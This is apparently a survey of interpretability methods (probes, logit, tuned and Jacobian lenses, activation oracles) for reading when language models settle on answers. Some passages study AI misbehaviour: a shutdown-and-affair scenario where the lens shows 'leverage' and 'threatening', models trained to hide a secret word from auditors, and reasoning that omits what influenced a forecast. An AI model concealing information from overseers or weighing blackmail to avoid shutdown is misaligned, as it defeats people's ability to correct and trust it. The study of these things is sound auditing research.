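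Two MMLU-Redux questions show the difference. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% before the reasoning began and did not change. When asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, the model first favoured the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

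Passages where the model backtracks or has a sudden insight sometimes reflect a real change in its internal answer. Boppana and colleagues counted these passages in 522 of DeepSeek-R1's replies. The 215 replies where the probe stayed at 90% confidence or more throughout had 0.020 per step, and the others had 0.045. They write in their abstract that the passages occur "almost exclusively" in replies with large shifts in the probe, but this overstates the contrast, since the rate in the consistently confident replies was still about half the rate in the others. The timing also varied. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS they tended to come before the shifts.

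Larger models formed their answers earlier. In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probes' average accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 55.38% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.41% at 32 billion. Forced answering did much worse than the probe in the smallest models, probably because those models handled being interrupted badly. In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. A probe is therefore a useful check on forced answering, particularly in small models.

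### Sums that are not ready in advance

Most of the questions so far draw on stored knowledge. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, chose problems that require calculation, such as:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

To find A, the model has to work out that B is 5 and then add 1. Each prompt included three solved examples that showed how to write out these steps. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every layer, token position and variable to predict which of the ten digits the variable stood for. Each probe had 10,000 training problems and 2,000 test problems, and no equation appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising sums such as 2 + 3 = 5. The labels were the correct values, which almost always matched the models' own answers because the models solved nearly all the problems.

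They counted a value as available from the first token position t at which some layer l gave an accuracy above 90%:

t* = min { t : max over l of acc(t, l) > 0.9 }

For Qwen2.5-7B, the probes' best accuracy anywhere in the problem statement was 17.9% for A and 50.5% for B, which needs only one addition. Accuracy for both reached 100% during the written reasoning, first for B and then for A. The order was the same in all nine models that Kudo and colleagues tested, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before the reasoning, accuracy never exceeded 26% for A and ranged from 29% to 67% for B. In problems with an extra equation irrelevant to the answer, the probes' accuracy for the unneeded variable never exceeded 44%.

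Kudo and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier version of Cox's work. They argue that answers to questions about sport can come from memory, while deduction, like arithmetic, requires steps, and Cox's probes also did poorly on deduction. This explanation fits, but the models may still be able to do these sums in advance. The Claude study described earlier found that a much larger model computed a three-step sum in a single pass when it had to answer immediately. The examples given to the models in Kudo's experiment had the steps written out, so the models may have left the computation until they wrote their own steps.

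Patching experiments supported the probe results. Kudo and colleagues replaced hidden states with those from a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing states in the problem statement rarely changed the final answer, but replacing them in the written steps did. The answer depended mainly on the most recent equation that contained the needed value. They conclude that the reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. But they kept the written steps fixed during patching, and those steps already contained lines such as "B = 5". The test therefore shows that the model used the numbers in the written steps, but it could not detect whether the problem statement influenced what the model wrote there.

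### The option first, the letter later

Multiple-choice questions also make runs harder to label, because the model has to both choose an option and find its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated these two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The models answered four-option school science questions without written reasoning. The researchers trained probes at the line break after the last option and at each token of the phrase that introduces the answer, which ends with an opening bracket.

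At the line break, probes could already read the winning option in the middle layers. At the bracket, just before the letter, they could read it only in the later layers. But in ordinary questions the second option is always B, so these results don't show whether a probe is reading the option's place or its letter. Wong and colleagues therefore reassigned the letters and left the options in their places. If the second option wins and now carries the letter D, a probe that reads the place will still indicate the second option, while one that reads the letter will indicate D. Without being retrained, the probes at the line break identified the winning option's place but not its letter, while those in the late layers near the bracket identified its letter but not its place.

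The models thus seem to select an option as soon as they have read all of them, and to look up its letter afterwards. However, when Wong and colleagues patched only the part of the hidden state that the four-way probe uses, this had a negligible effect on the answer at the line break and a strong effect at the bracket. The early signal predicts the choice, but the model does not appear to produce the letter directly from it.

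Other information in the same region does affect the answer. Wong and colleagues also transferred complete hidden states at the line breaks after individual options, matching options with the same content. The effect was between 0.70 and 1.02, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the original answer's score is fully restored. The probe may therefore have found only one trace of a choice that the network passes on in another form. Wong and colleagues caution that the models are small, that they used one prompt format, and that a model may work differently when it reasons first. Even so, the result is a practical reason to shuffle options and letters independently, because a researcher who looks only for the letter can miss a choice that is already present.

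### When the evidence changes but the text does not

Probes can also help show whether the written reasoning reflects what influenced an answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on EF-8B, the smaller of the two Eternis forecasting models, by removing one news article at a time from its prompts. Their probe uses attention pooling to estimate whether the model's answer will turn out to be right, rather than which answer it will give, so the estimate can be compared with the probability the model states.

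For 354 questions, they ran the original prompt and each shortened prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They called a removal influential if it moved the average by more than 0.05, which happened 460 times. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed, and subtracted the variation between repeated runs of the original prompt. In 107 of the influential cases, or 23%, the wording changed no more than it would have by chance.

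In those 107 cases the probe's estimate still moved, by 0.065 on average, and in 78.5% of them it moved in the same direction as the stated probability. Sarfati and colleagues compared these with cases where the forecast changed by as much but the text changed too, and there the probe's estimate moved by 0.088. The hidden states therefore reflected something that the text did not show, though less strongly than when the text showed it.

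The 23% figure could be too high or too low. With only three samples per prompt, an average can shift by 0.05 through sampling alone. The probe uses hidden states from the same runs, so its predictions could reflect the same chance shift. The text measure compared words and character sequences, so it could miss a small but important change, such as "likely" becoming "unlikely".

Sarfati and colleagues found that the model's reasoning disclosed an article's influence much more often when they added a false article than when they removed a real one. On 81.2% of 489 questions, the model's forecast followed the false article and its reasoning cited it. On only 2.5%, the forecast followed the article but the reasoning didn't mention it. The rates from the two tests have different bases, so they are not directly comparable. The tests also differ because a model can cite an article it was given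 but has no way to mention one it never received.

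## Reading intermediate layers as words

A probe finds only the property that its labels describe. A lens turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words without using labelled answers, so the researcher doesn't have to know in advance what to look for.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 under the name logit lens. It takes the hidden state h after some layer, rescales it as the model does before producing output (norm), and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U to get a score for every token:

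logit lens(h) = W_U · norm(h)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so hidden states in late layers already resemble the final one, and the logit lens reads them well. It often returns nonsense in early layers, because the network may represent a word in a different direction there than near the output.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues added a learned correction for each layer, a matrix A and a vector b, and called the result the tuned lens:

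tuned lens(h) = W_U · norm(A h + b)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities, so this method needs no labelled answers either.

### Early guesses and later revisions

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to track the early guesses described in the background section. Their models were GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave each model passages from English Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and recorded the top token after every layer. Their main measure is the flip rate:

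flip rate(layer) = share of passages where the layer's top token differs from the model's final prediction

In Pythia, the first layer's guess later changed almost 80% of the time when it was one of the ten most common tokens, and close to 100% of the time when it was outside the thousand most common. These rarer tokens were the top guess for about 10% of passages in the early layers and roughly 40% at the end. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

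The pattern depends on the choice of lens. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers of the same models. Gupta and colleagues think that the logit lens cannot decode these states, and that rare tokens rank highest only because most of the vocabulary is rare. The tuned lens could instead be biased towards common tokens, because when a hidden state contains little information about the next word, a lens trained to match the final output does best by falling back on word frequencies. To test this, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the influence of the word "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent early guess, which makes an artefact of training less likely. But "guess" may still be too strong a word, since the early states might contain little information about the next word and no prediction of "the" at all.

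The number of layers a prediction needs depends on the kind of token. In Pythia and Llama 3, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" and "a" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average when they were the final prediction. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. When Pythia correctly completed a factual statement with a three-token answer, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Choosing how the answer begins apparently takes more layers than completing it. One-token answers appeared around layer 15.

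The results on fixed options are the most important for anyone looking for a fast answer. In the middle layers of Pythia, the top option on exam questions kept changing, with some preference for A. When the model judged the sentiment of a text, on average "positive" ranked ahead of "negative" until the last layer. Llama 3 ranked "neutral" highly, although it was not one of the options. A reading from a middle layer can therefore show an option the model favours whatever the question.

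### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. Like the tuned lens, it corrects for the different directions that layers use, but it finds the correction by measuring how changes to the hidden state affect later outputs.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in a final hidden state changes when one number in a middle hidden state changes slightly. The researchers calculated it for the position they changed and for all later positions, then averaged over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

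J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over passages, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer. The lens then replaces all the remaining layers with that matrix:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

Suppose a model's states each have two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". A middle layer holds (3, 1), so the logit lens reads "cat". But raising the first number by 1 at this layer raises the second number of the final state by 2, and raising the second number by 1 raises the first number of the final state by 1. Then J h = (1, 6), so the Jacobian lens reads "dog".

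Averaging is needed because the sensitivities in a single prompt combine a hidden state's general tendency to make the model say a word with how the model is using that word in that prompt. In the question about the animal that spins webs, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to write "8", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone could translate the "spider" state as "8". Few other passages involve counting legs, so averaging mostly removes this effect but keeps the tendency to say "spider".

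*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why such a crude average works. For a quantity f that depends on hidden states with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma states that

average of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f, h) · Cov(h, h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the matrix that a least-squares fit would use to predict f from h. So under this assumption the averaged Jacobian is also the best linear readout of the final states. Real hidden states are not exactly Gaussian, and the analysis describes how the lens then differs from the best readout.

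The tuned lens is trained only to match the model's output, and the Anthropic researchers found that it tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer too soon. They considered it less useful than the logit lens for following a computation. The logit lens recovered much of the same content as the Jacobian lens, so it may be good enough for a first look, but it was less reliable, especially in earlier layers.

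### What the readings showed in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Some readings showed a choice before the model expressed it. One prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and stated that the last outcome had made Sonnet 4.5 either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with a single letter. The prompt named both strategies, but at the end of the prompt the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these representations between versions reversed the letter, so the reading reflected something the model used.

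The lens also showed computation unrelated to the text the model was writing. When asked to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, the model copied the sentence correctly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in one layer and "seven" in a later one.

A word in the lens can also name something the model considers and rejects. In one test scenario, an AI assistant discovers that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. Just before Sonnet 4.5 replied, the lens's top words included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Yet across 180 ordinary runs on six versions of the scenario, the model never attempted blackmail.

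Independent evidence is still limited. The commentaries Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include one by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method finds something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made up after seeing the results. Lists of suggestive words carry this risk because a reader can usually find a story that fits some of the words.

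### What the Jacobian lens misses

Each direction in the lens corresponds to one token, so an idea that takes several tokens to express has no direction of its own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to overcome this limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the logit and tuned lenses have the same limit.

How informative the readings are also depends on the layer. In Sonnet 4.5 they are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. Earlier readings are noisy, and later ones mostly show the next token. The noise could mean that the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens fails there. *U-Space* (2026) applied the lens to other models to study uncertainty, always at two-thirds of the network's depth. It also tried the R-Lens, a variant designed to read earlier layers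 more cleanly, but found no improvement there for its task.

The directions in the lens account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states at any depth, and a model can rely on information that never appears in the lens. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages whose lines had a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right place, which requires some record of the line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared at many positions. So when an answer doesn't appear in the lens, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

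A word can also appear only because it is related to another word. After the model had read "shark" at the start of a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When a list contained 80 words from one category, the model had read only a few of them before nearly every word on the list ranked in the top 25 in at least one layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any time. So several candidate answers from the same category may appear together even if the model has not weighed each of them.

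To find out which abilities depend on these representations, the researchers suppressed them in Sonnet 4.5. At every token position, across a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest directions in the lens. They spared any token that was already among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, so that they would not simply delete the answer it was about to write. They tested fourteen tasks:

| Effect of suppression | Tasks |
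|---|---|
| Little or none, even at the heaviest setting | MMLU multiple choice, finding the odd one out, copying an answer out of a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar |
| Scores well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia questions, analogies, decoding a cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets |
| Much larger without written reasoning than with it | School maths problems, answered directly and with reasoning |

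Anthropic's plain-language summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive. That fits the results on multiple-choice questions but not those on trivia questions, which also test recall. The format may explain the difference, since a model can pick a multiple-choice option by comparing it with the question but has to produce a trivia answer itself. If so, the lens may show little of how a model arrives at multiple-choice answers, which most studies of fast answers use.

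The maths result suggests that written steps partly replace these hidden representations, so the lens should reveal more about forced answers than about answers reached through long reasoning.

### Asking another model to read the hidden states

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, also called activations. A user can ask in plain language whether a text is positive or what word the other model is hiding, and the oracle answers with a sentence instead of a list of tokens.

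Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle from a copy of the model it was to read. Its prompt gives the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, early in the oracle's own network, they added a hidden state v from the other model to the oracle's hidden state h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h, so the oracle gets no information about v's length. The oracles' training data contained about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded states. The last kind needs no human labels. For Qwen3-8B, training took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

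The hardest tests involved information that appeared nowhere in the text. In one, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used hidden states. The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four such auditing tasks. Still, most answers in the secret-word test were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle will usually give an answer even when it has little basis for one.

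### An oracle and the car-wash question

Heejin Jo used one of these oracles in *Committed Before Reasoning* to look for an early commitment. Jo selected 16 replies in which Qwen3-8B recommended walking to the car wash, which is 100 metres away in the question described earlier, and six in which it recommended driving. Jo gave the oracle short stretches of hidden states from a layer halfway through the network.

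The oracle's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. As a check, Jo first used hidden states from the point where the model was writing its recommendation to walk. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and in 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" An oracle's failure to find an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent, unless the same question works in a case where the answer is known to be present.

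A question with two options also forces the oracle to choose when there is nothing to find. It output "walk" in 4 of 23 cases (17%) on hidden states from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic, and in 15 of 22 cases (68%) on hidden states from just before the model's recommendation. It also output "walk" for five of the eight stretches that contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", so it was not simply repeating nearby words.

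This shows that the hidden states were related to walking, but it is weaker evidence that the model had committed to an answer. The oracle output "walk" for 10 of the 16 replies that later recommended walking and for 5 of the 6 that later recommended driving, so its output did not predict the recommendation. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. However, these readings came immediately before the model wrote its recommendation, when a model about to write "drive" should already have switched to driving. The oracle may instead have detected the topic, because a distance of 100 metres suggests walking and the unrelated prompts contained nothing similar. At the start of the reply, before any reasoning, it output "walk" for only 6 of the 16 walking replies, and with so few cases this could differ from the 17% baseline by chance.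 Jo describes the results as preliminary, and they come from one model, one question and one layer.

### When to trust an oracle

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether an oracle's confidence predicts whether its answer is right. They ran four oracles on the secret-word task with 20 possible words and measured confidence in three ways. They had the oracle state its confidence as a number, sampled 20 answers and measured how often the most common one appeared, or gave the oracle all 20 words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. They collected 6,000 answers per oracle for each method. The AUROC columns show how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

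| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, scored list | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement of 20 | AUROC, scored list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Scoring the list of possible answers worked best on every oracle, partly because free answers were often generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the correct word. Scoring should therefore suit reading fast answers to questions with fixed options, where the list is already available. Jo's baseline shows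 that the oracle's preference among the options also needs checking.

Accuracy also depends on the layer. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle identified the word 41% of the time from states three-quarters of the way through the network, but only 6% from the halfway point.

An oracle can also learn not to report something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expected that training an oracle on a model with a secret word would help it read that model. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the copies' hidden states. For models that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. The differences were smaller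 for models trained to refuse to discuss their secret.

The information had still reached the oracles. A simple probe on their own hidden states identified the word far more often than chance, and undoing the special training in a few middle layers made the word more likely again. One possible reason is that the secret was in every training example, so it never helped the oracle tell them apart. Whatever the reason, an oracle that has not trained on the suspect model is safer for an audit.

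### Words planned ahead

Some early readings show a word the model will write later. When Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night", the Jacobian lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, several words before the model wrote it. Replacing "fight" with "light" in the model's internal representation also changed the word before the ending from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending influenced the wording that led up to it.

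Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for such plans in 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on the hidden state at the line break to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly outperformed probes on the next token. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

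Ma and Rui then used patching to test whether the models used this information. They replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, for example "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line followed the new rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, it did so 63% of the time when they patched the best single layer. In the other 13 models, it did so at most 7% of the time, even when they patched all layers at once. Most of those models followed the new rhyme only when the patch was applied to the last word of the first line. Those models apparently took the rhyme from that word when generating the rhyming word, even though a probe could already read the rhyme at the line break.

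In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads, which copy information between positions, accounted for about 90% of the effect. Llama 3.1 70B showed no such shift, so size alone does not explain the difference. The result rests on five pairs of couplets, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%. Any word with the new rhyme counted as a success, so the line break may encode a rhyme but not yet a particular word.

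When a lens shows "no" before the reasoning, it could be showing a word the model plans to write or a judgement that the statement is false. The model can complete the couplet with either "fight" or "light" without making a mistake. A judgement can be wrong, and it should stay the same whether the model expresses it as "no", "false" or the letter B. Telling the model to write "yes" for false statements distinguishes the two, because it changes the planned word without changing the judgement.

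## Checking what a readout shows

A probe can predict a model's answer without detecting a decision. The model may be about to write the answer, or the question may make one answer likely. The probe may also rely on a surface cue such as length, or it may have learned the task from its own training examples. A researcher can test these explanations by changing the labels, the token positions or the questions, because each explanation predicts different results.

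### What the probe has learned by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the usual test for a probe that learns too much by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe again. Such a control task has no pattern to find, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

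selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was hardly better at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Hewitt and Liang raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 by shrinking its middle layer from 1,000 units to 10, with almost no loss of accuracy.

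*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this design because the best solution to the control task is a lookup table of words and labels. A high control score therefore shows that a probe could have memorised words, but the probe may have solved the real task differently.

Random labels are of little use for checking answer probes, because these probes are tested on new questions. The gap between training and test accuracy is more informative. Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size to predict the final answer to logic puzzles from hidden states before the reasoning began. As the probes grew to 6.3 million parameters, accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30.0% to 95.9%, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, which is about chance.

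This comparison works only if the training and test sets share no questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because examples built from the same item were in both sets.

### Cues in the text and the question

Some cues, such as the position in the reasoning, recur even when the questions are new. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and patched each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the patched run would give the right answer. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks.

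Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe could have done well by detecting only a hidden state's position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among the hidden states at each position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between the labels and the hidden states. Probes trained on these labels scored only 0.552. In a second control, all hidden states at the same position shared one random label, and the probes scored 0.615. Position therefore explains only a small part of the original score.

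A readout can also seem to show planning when it only reflects the input's length. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that early hidden states predicted the length of the reasoning on Parity, a task in which the model counts how often a digit appears in a sequence and says whether the total is odd or even. Longer sequences take longer to count, so this prediction does not require planning. The predictions were poor on a task about paths through a graph, where the input's length does not reveal the reasoning's length.

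A graph of probe accuracy during the reasoning can mislead because fewer runs reach the later positions. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe that predicted whether the answer would be right became less accurate further into the reasoning. But the sample had shrunk from 1,500 runs after four tokens to 566 after 512, and its mix of questions had changed. Among questions of similar difficulty, the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

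The wording of a question may also reveal the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden-state probes with predictors that used only prompt features. Text features alone were 94–95% accurate at telling whether a question concerned something after the model's training cutoff, because the question often mentions a year, while the hidden-state probe reached 98.2%. The hidden state added at most about 3 percentage points when predicting whether the model would answer correctly.

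Kirin's study shows how much a result can shrink as the controls improve. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and a looped design that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. It answered logic questions with "True", "False" or "Unknown". Kirin first tried to use all the text before the final-answer line to predict whether the answer would be right. An audit then showed that 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion in that text.

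Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded runs that had already stated an answer. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote. On 1,164 further questions with longer proofs, the probe reached 0.683, but a predictor combining token confidence with simple facts about the question, such as its length and number of proof steps, reached 0.681. The two together reached 0.734, so the probe and the question features overlapped a good deal.

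Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it detected something about the run itself. But a simple text classifier given the same 48 tokens scored the right answer higher in 75% of the pairs, so a reader could have found the signal in the text.

### The next name or the final answer

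A model's reasoning often includes candidate answers that the model later rejects. Just before one of these candidates appears, the next word differs from the final answer, so Han and colleagues could test which of the two a probe detects.

Han and colleagues used DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic logic puzzles in which every candidate appears once, in the same role and in a random place, so that no surface feature reveals the answer. Qwen3.5-4B wrote its reasoning as ordinary text, with its thinking mode off, and solved 98.7% of the puzzles. The researchers selected correct runs in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one. From each of these 353 runs, they took the last layer's hidden state just before the wrong name. They then trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the next name and the other to predict the final answer.

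The accuracy was 0.966 for the next name and 0.221 for the final answer. These figures need different baselines. With K candidates, guessing finds the final answer 1/K of the time, which averages 0.186 here. The next name is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had only learned to rule out the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time, or 0.234 on average. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its baseline:

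emission gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

Han and colleagues report 0.696, with a 95% interval of 0.648 to 0.744; the difference is due to rounding. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 0.575 on the same puzzles. Qwen3.5-4B had a gap of 0.511 on a public set of logical deduction problems, although some of the positions there came after the model had named the answer.

The same result appears before the last layer, where the model has to have its next word ready. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next name could be read at layer 20 of 32 with an accuracy of 0.906, while accuracy for the final answer stayed near its baseline in every layer tested. The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. A high score at the end of the reasoning may therefore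 be weak evidence of when the model decided.

A low score could also mean that the probe is insensitive. To check this, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the right candidate's vector to the hidden states, then retrained the probe for the final answer:

| Strength of the planted signal | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.221 |
| 0.03 | 0.249 |
| 0.1 | 0.317 |
| 1 | 0.975 |

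So the probe would have detected a signal of this kind at a tenth of full strength. The model could still encode the final answer more weakly than that, or in a direction that the planted signal did not cover.

Han and colleagues tried to test whether the model uses what the probes detect by steering the hidden state towards another candidate. They first checked the method at the point where the model writes its answer. Steering did not change the answer in any of 400 runs, so the test was inconclusive.

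In an exploratory follow-up, Han and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state before one name with the one from before another name. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of runs, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. This is nearly what one would expect, since the state just before a word has to contain what the model needs to write it. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of runs, which suggests that it did not depend on the name mentioned along the way. But they had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none.

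### A setting where the final answer dominates

The order was reversed when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with its thinking mode on. Han and colleagues defined the next mention as the first option letter to appear within the following 64 tokens, and used every position where that letter differed from the final answer. Their attention probe was like the one Boppana and colleagues used. Han and colleagues fixed the rules before generating the data.

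Across 467 test questions at layer 22, the probe for the final answer exceeded its baseline by 0.628 and the probe for the next letter exceeded its own by 0.230. The difference was 0.398 (interval 0.336 to 0.459), and the result at layer 31 was almost the same.

The probe was not just copying letters from the text. It already exceeded its baseline by 0.402 before the model had mentioned any option letter. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter would have gained only 0.175. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

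The comparison is uneven, however, because the final answer stays the same throughout a run while the next letter keeps changing. Even a predictor that always gave the best single letter for each question would get the next letter right only 57.7% of the time. The gap between the scores therefore does not measure how much information the hidden states hold about each target.

Several things changed at once between the two experiments:

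| | Next mention stronger | Final answer stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| Thinking mode | Off, with reasoning requested in the prompt | On |
| Task | Logic puzzles | MMLU multiple choice |
| Positions | Just before a wrong name | Wherever the next letter differs from the answer |
| Distance to the mention | One token | Up to 64 tokens |
| Input to the probe | One hidden state | Hidden states of all tokens so far |
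| Runs | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |

At least two of these changes probably favoured the final answer. A mention up to 64 tokens away is harder to predict than the next word, and an attention probe can find an answer stored at earlier tokens.

Han and colleagues tried to separate the causes by testing both models on both tasks with the MMLU procedure. On the puzzles, the probes for the next mention did not train reliably, so the comparison has no valid results there. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 0.356 at layer 19, in what they class as an exploratory analysis. If that result holds, the same model can show either order, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the difference.

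Another experiment by Han and colleagues shows why shuffled labels are useful. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the next option again seemed to dominate. But a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 42.6%, above the 33.3% expected from guessing, because models tend to discuss options in order, which makes some letters more likely than others. They therefore did not count this experiment as support.

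### The question's answer or the run's answer

An answer probe may also detect the answer that the question implies, even when the model goes on to give a different one. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of the looped model's reasoning to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's own option only 17.4% of the time.

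The training labels help explain this. Kirin labelled each run with the model's own answer, but about 88% of those answers were correct, so a probe could do well by learning to predict the correct answer instead. Using the model's own answers as labels does little to prevent this when the model is rarely wrong.

Kirin also compared runs on the same question that ended in different options. The probe followed each run's own option 54% of the time over 214 pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. Its predictions seem to depend more on the question than on the run. However, Kirin tested just one small model with three answer options, and the runs may have diverged only after the 48 tokens the probe used.

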